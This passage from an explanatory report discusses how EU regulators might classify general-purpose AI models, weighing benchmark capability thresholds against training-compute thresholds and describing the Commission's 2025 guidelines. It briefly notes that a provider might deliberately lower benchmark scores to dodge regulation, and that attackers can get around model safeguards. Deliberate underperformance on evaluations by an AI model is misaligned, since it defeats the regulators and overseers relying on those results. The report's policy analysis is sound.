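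To save money, a provider would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65%. It would then run GPQA and MATH on the models that passed, and run the expensive agent tests only on the strongest. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. By July 2025 they already considered GPT-4o an outdated reference, and they suspected that HumanEval could no longer distinguish between the leading models. When the threshold rises, an older model can lose its high-impact status even though it is just as dangerous as before.

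Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one of the weakest models in the sample, has a MATH score of 73%, the same as OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure is surely wrong, and may be one of the values the researchers estimated to fill gaps in the data. They found that removing any one benchmark barely changed the ranking, but this check does not show whether someone ran a model incorrectly.

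The two studies' illustrative thresholds give contradictory results for GPT-4o, which would be among the most advanced general-purpose models under one set but not general-purpose under the other. Neither study recommends making its thresholds law, but a regulator that adopted both methods would have to set the thresholds together.

### What safety benchmarks can and cannot show

A model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, for instance if it readily helps with cyberattacks. General benchmarks do not test for this. Vanschoren recommends classifying models using both general benchmarks and safety benchmarks, which check directly whether a model produces harmful output.

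Existing tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, and several groups are working on tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vanschoren describes the tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. Both are among the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires GPAI providers to assess.

Safety benchmarks are much better at revealing specific problems than at showing that a model is safe, because a fixed set of questions can miss unforeseen behaviour and a skilled attacker can find a way around the model's safeguards. Vanschoren therefore considers red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, indispensable. Because thorough testing is expensive, it would mainly apply to models that had passed a capability threshold, had triggered a warning about manipulation or loss of control, or were intended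 for sensitive settings such as medical diagnosis.

### Training compute or measured capability?

JRC researchers are among the critics of benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) is an interdisciplinary review of problems in AI evaluation, and four of its seven authors also edited GPAI studies. Burden and colleagues cite it when they reject simple averages of benchmark scores. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right, and a gain of ten percentage points means more for a model at 90% than for one at 30%. Training may also have exposed the model to the test questions, and a provider might deliberately lower a score to avoid regulation.

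Training compute avoids several of these problems. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. An earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben's co-author Lennart Heim wrote with Leonie Koessler (2024), argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny.

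The relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, which weakens compute as a measure. Better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute, and reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer after training. Developers can also train small models on the output of large ones. In the results from Burden and colleagues, for example, the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters outscored a Llama model with 405 billion.

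A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Meta reports training the large Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would therefore presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the ability test would not even class it as general-purpose at a threshold of 4.0.

Burden and colleagues plotted ability against compute and found that larger models generally scored higher, with diminishing gains. However, the compute axis appears to be wrong. It ends at around 10²² FLOP, which a model with 90 billion parameters would pass after training on only 19 billion tokens. The plot therefore cannot show which ability score corresponds to a legal compute threshold.

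Regulators can use compute to identify a model before it exists, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it does. Erben and colleagues want to use compute to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and they recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one catches too many older models. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

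### What the Commission adopted

The Commission chose training compute as a criterion in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, shortly after the expert pool finished its work. Under these guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the capabilities a model must have, and wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily.

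In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges input from the JRC's expert pool but does not identify which advice it followed. Its reasoning starts from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. Training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes 10²³ FLOP. An earlier working paper had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples were academic research projects and not typical of what the Act should cover.

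Capability still matters in exceptional cases. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Unusually versatile models can also qualify as general-purpose when their training compute is below the threshold. The guidelines give examples of such cases but no test for identifying them, and a method like ADeLe could help with this. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may take benchmarks into account later.

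The Commission made a similar choice for modified models. Pacchiardi and colleagues had suggested either measuring how far a model's abilities or answers have changed, or using a substitute such as the amount of computation and data used in the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to check, but a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

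The guidelines left the systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP because changing it requires a separate legal act. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the FAQ, full enforcement starts in August 2026, when the Commission can begin imposing fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The earlier studies and HUMAINT's present role

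There is little public evidence that the 2020 readiness report or the ranking of occupations influenced a particular EU or OECD decision. Neither Article 51 nor the Commission's criterion for GPAI models uses readiness levels or occupational exposure, partly because the Act's GPAI chapter regulates individual models, whereas the earlier studies assessed whole technologies and occupations. The clearest sign of the occupational work's influence is the list of 14 abilities, which reached the AI Office through the study by Burden and colleagues.

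HUMAINT still combines research with advice on EU AI policy. The JRC has supported work on the AI Act since 2020, and Gómez edited all six GPAI studies with David Fernández Llorca, also of the JRC in Seville.
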